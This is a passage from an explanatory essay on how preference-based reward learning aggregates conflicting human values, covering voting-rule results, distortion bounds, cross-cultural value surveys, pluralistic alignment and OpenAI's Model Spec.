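Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of reward learning always ranks answers by their average win rate when each answer can have its own score. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which three of five people like blue best but the Borda count picks red.

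B might still be the better choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. The usual criticism is that the Borda count also rewards bland answers.

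The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison, and this is harder to defend. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win by 60 to 40. Adding reworded copies of an answer can also change the winner. If the annotators compared four nearly identical versions of A with B and C, each version would have an average win rate of 0.54 and B would have 0.52. Language models easily produce many versions of one answer, so this could happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but a developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

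Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would win.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two theorems about group decisions to preference training. The first, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, implies that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid letting one person decide everything. The second, by Amartya Sen, implies that a rule that always respects unanimous preferences can't also guarantee even two people the final say over one private matter each.

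Developers can change the winner without asking anyone a new question. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model, which would put A first in the example. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) makes the choice of voting rule explicit by providing training objectives that approximate several rules. A technical decision that most of the 100 people would never hear about can therefore determine whether their "values" put A or B first.

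The conflict with majorities may be less common in practice than the example suggests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that preference training respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison, as is often the case. But a reward model generalizes across similar comparisons, so if different people label them, it will probably still be trained on something like a 60–40 split.

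Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any single ranking must therefore go against at least one of these majorities.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain in large collections of preferences. But a cycle among poor answers needn't prevent one answer from beating all the rest. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that there must be a cycle if no answer beats all the others, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

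### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 point of usefulness by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

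Here the majority gets its way and a minority loses a lot, whereas in the example with three answers the majority loses. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which outcome would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average usefulness from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The usual method does so when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, but in the Pell Grant example they don't.

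Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be. They describe a reward model trained on many people's comparisons as the preferences of a "mythical user", and measure

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

The analysis assumes that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the person picks the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. A number c sets how reliable people are. With c = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every possible method has a worst-case distortion of at least 2.5 at this setting, which means it can lose 60% of the achievable utility.

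Standard preference training has a higher worst-case distortion than the best possible method. This distortion grows at least in proportion to c, and it can grow exponentially when developers keep the model close to its starting point during training, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single score, but looks for a mix of answers that does as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any other mix. Its worst-case distortion is about c/2, the lowest possible. If preferences form the three-way cycle above, it gives each answer a third of the time. All these figures are worst cases for specially constructed populations, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

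More informative data would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between strong opposing preferences, because both produce an even split. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Such a limit could protect the low-income students, but someone has to decide how much harm to allow.

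A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. The theorem about win rates assumes that every answer can have its own score, but a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem with an example involving one person.

Suppose this person's score for an answer is half its detail plus all its warmth, and the reward model has a limited total weight to split between the two. Answer X has a detail of 1 and a warmth of 0, answer Y has 0 for both, and answer Z has a detail of −0.01 and a warmth of 0.01, so the person slightly prefers Z to Y. Two of the three comparisons involve X, whose detail differs greatly from the others'. The best overall fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks Y above Z, the reverse of the person's preference,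 even though the model learned from this person alone. Disagreements among several people can limit the weights in a similar way.

Earlier work had shown that a simple linear reward model can fail like this, and Hollender and Kraiczy proved that some more flexible ones can too. They treat written principles as the voters, so the result also concerns models trained on a constitution. A reward model could score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. These are constructed examples, and they also showed that the guarantee holds for linear models in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover every direction evenly. Choosing the comparisons carefully may prevent some of these failures.

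### What people value and what is right

Even if a developer solved all these problems and knew exactly what humanity values on balance, whether an AI system should follow those values would be a separate question. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a system that followed their values would have helped to enforce it.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations should describe the range of values a model expresses instead of declaring what the model ought to be. This separates describing a model's values from choosing them, but a developer still has to decide what to train the model to do.

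The study by Zhou and colleagues complicates the goal of making models represent the world's population more faithfully. Five models answered World Values Survey questions, and three language models judged whether each answer violated any article of a human rights charter. The table's first row shows how strongly a model's similarity to a country was associated with that country being Western. The other rows show the percentage of answers judged to violate each charter.

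| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with Western countries | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Southeast Asian charter | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. Those figures match a comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as well as Qwen under the Declaration and had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. It also agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is, and that avoiding pregnancy is a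 woman's responsibility.

The differences are also small. The percentages imply roughly 350 answers per model, so BLOOM had only about six more violations than GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration. The judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also among the models tested. They agreed with the human classification on 91% of a sample of 150 answers. Some of the answers they flagged were claims about what happens rather than value judgements. For example, they counted it as a violation of political rights when GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections.

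So the study provides little evidence that models become worse on human rights as they become less Western, but the dilemma doesn't depend on such a trend. When the survey asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said never. A model that accurately represented opinion in Tajikistan would answer "never" only 23% of the time. Few people who want more representative models want that, and a larger or better survey wouldn't change their minds.

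One could reply that human rights are human values too. A developer who refuses to match approval of wife-beating is siding with other people, including the African, Arab and Asian governments that adopted charters committed to equality, which is a good answer to the charge that only a Western standard could condemn the practice. But the system then follows some human values and overrides others, and the training data doesn't determine which.

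Coyne distinguishes three reasons a developer might follow annotators' judgements. Annotators may be applying the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to consider, so the developer can overrule them freely. They may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what their community finds acceptable. Or they may have authority to settle the matter, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if they are a representative group and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions.

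None of these reasons makes web text the final authority on how an AI system should behave. Its writers weren't applying a developer's standards, they weren't a representative group, and nobody asked them to make rules for AI, so they have no such authority. What they wrote may be evidence of what is right, but other evidence and arguments can outweigh it, so a system that treated it as evidence would sometimes have to depart from it.

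### Fair principles and idealized values

Two well-known proposals for aligning AI don't depend on people's current opinions being right or consistent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He discussed several ways to look for these principles, such as identifying ones that different moral traditions already support for their own reasons, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's views through voting. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating the different values people hold.

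Survey results can't confirm or refute this view. A finding that a model resembles rich Europeans doesn't show which principles would be fair, and people can disagree about divorce while accepting the same procedure for handling the disagreement. Surveys can still help, for example by showing that a supposedly shared principle has little support in some countries. The voting theorems are a bigger problem for Gabriel's approach, because people who agree to vote still have to choose a voting rule.

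Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a target for a future superintelligent system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where these idealized wishes agreed. On this view, a person in Tajikistan who now excuses wife-beating might reject it after learning and reflecting more.

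Current survey answers can't refute this proposal either, because they come from people who haven't gone through the process. Even a deep disagreement today might disappear, and a current consensus might turn out to be a shared mistake. But because nobody has gone through the process, nobody can check the system's conclusions against what such people would want, and it is uncertain how far their wishes would agree. A model that has learned what people write now might be a useful starting point for the process, but it hasn't carried it out.

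### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers have given up on a single target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, published by Sorensen and colleagues in 2024, distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. For the question about the job abroad, they would work as follows:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable views in one reply, including the case for going and the case for staying.
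- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, such as group A's or group B's.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers over many conversations match the population's, so if the population is evenly divided, the model says yes half the time.

Only distributional pluralism is limited by the triangle inequality, because it still uses one answer distribution for everybody. It is useful for simulating a population, but if used to give advice, it would tell half the people with the same problem to stay and the other half to leave.

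Steerable pluralism can in principle match each group's views, but models told to answer for a group often exaggerate its typical opinions and leave out its internal disagreements. A steerable model could also tell people whatever their group already believes, and its developer would have to decide whether it should defend wife-beating when a user asks for a perspective that condones it.

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents several reasonable views instead of choosing one, which suits a chatbot that discusses politics. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and presenting several views doesn't help a system that must act. For example, an AI agent that handles a family's money can't both send the same money to the parents and keep it.

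Reward models can also preserve some disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can reveal a conflict in the data. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. One of the new models preferred it for 32.1%. But when the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 points lower than the ordinary model's. Keeping the disagreement therefore helped only after they added a rule for handling it, which was to be cautious about answers that some annotators might consider very bad.

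These methods need data that records who disagrees with whom. For the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with language models and rate the replies. PRISM links each rating to a person and their background. Its main limitation for comparing cultures is that each person rated only their own conversations, as Saakyan and colleagues note. If Kenyans give lower ratings than Canadians, they may have stricter standards or may have had worse conversations. Another dataset, DICES-990, has about 52 ratings per conversation, which makes disagreement much easier to see, but the ratings come from only 119 people living in the United States and India.

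### Values that a developer states

OpenAI writes down the values it wants its models to have. Its Model Spec is a public description of how the models should behave, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains the five values:

- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
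- **Harm minimization:** respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable effects of the model's actions.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- **Care:** paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

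The values in this approach are not presented as an average of humanity's, so a survey showing that many people disagree wouldn't prove the document wrong. The approach also makes clear who is responsible. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. Many requests therefore require identifying only what one user wants, which is far easier than ranking everyone's values.

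OpenAI has consulted the public to some extent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports a pilot study of an earlier version with more than 1,000 users. In August 2025, OpenAI also published a survey comparing the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the Spec, and it changed some of the passages they disagreed with. In Coyne's terms, these people provided evidence but didn't have authority, because OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt. The American participants in Collective Constitutional AI came closer to having authority because their votes helped determine the principles, though only for an experimental model.

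A written list doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalize the principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The difficult cases are those where two stated values conflict, such as when a user freely chooses something that will probably harm them.

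The Spec also continues to rely on learned values. OpenAI wants its models to understand and apply human values in unfamiliar situations that the written guidance may not fully cover. The instruction to follow relevant social norms doesn't list those norms, so a model has to draw on what it learned in training. If an eldest child in Lagos asks about a job abroad without mentioning where they live, the model may apply norms that are more common in Amsterdam.
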